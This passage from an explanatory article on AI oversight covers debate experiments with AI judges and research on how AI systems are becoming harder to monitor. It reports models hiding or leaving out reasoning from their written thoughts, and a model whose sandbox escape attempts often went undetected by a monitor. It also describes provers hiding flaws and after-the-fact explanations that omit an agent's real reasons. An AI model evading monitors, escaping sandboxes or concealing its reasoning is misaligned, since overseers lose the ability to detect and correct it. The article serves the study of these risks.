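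Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. The fall could be due to chance.

Guessing between the two statements would give 50%, so 57.6% is far too low for a judge whose decision is supposed to settle a long argument. Barnes had recommended on the forum that researchers use well-trained judges and test whether they reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether debate beats a baseline. None of these three experiments used an argument long enough to conceal a flaw, so obfuscation with current models remains largely untested.

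### Steps that nobody writes down

Every method of checking steps requires access to the steps. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

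Models can now solve harder problems without writing anything down. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models that AISI had tested managed problems of at most about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, although this is still hard for them over tens of thousands of words.

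A monitor that sees only actions misses more. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what a model can do, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

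Hidden reasoning does little harm when a model proves a theorem, because the model can write out a checkable proof afterwards. A debater can also construct an argument after reaching its answer. Barnes and Christiano noted that even honest debaters may have to do this, because their real reasons rely on intuitions the judge doesn't share.

Hidden reasoning matters more when people want to know why an agent did something. An explanation written afterwards can be correct at every step and still omit the real reason. Hidden reasoning may also weaken debate. To deal with provers that hide flaws, Irving suggested that the estimator should be a similar model that can see the prover's thoughts or context. But if the prover does the equivalent of 40 minutes' work without writing it down, the estimator will learn little from the written thoughts about where to look.
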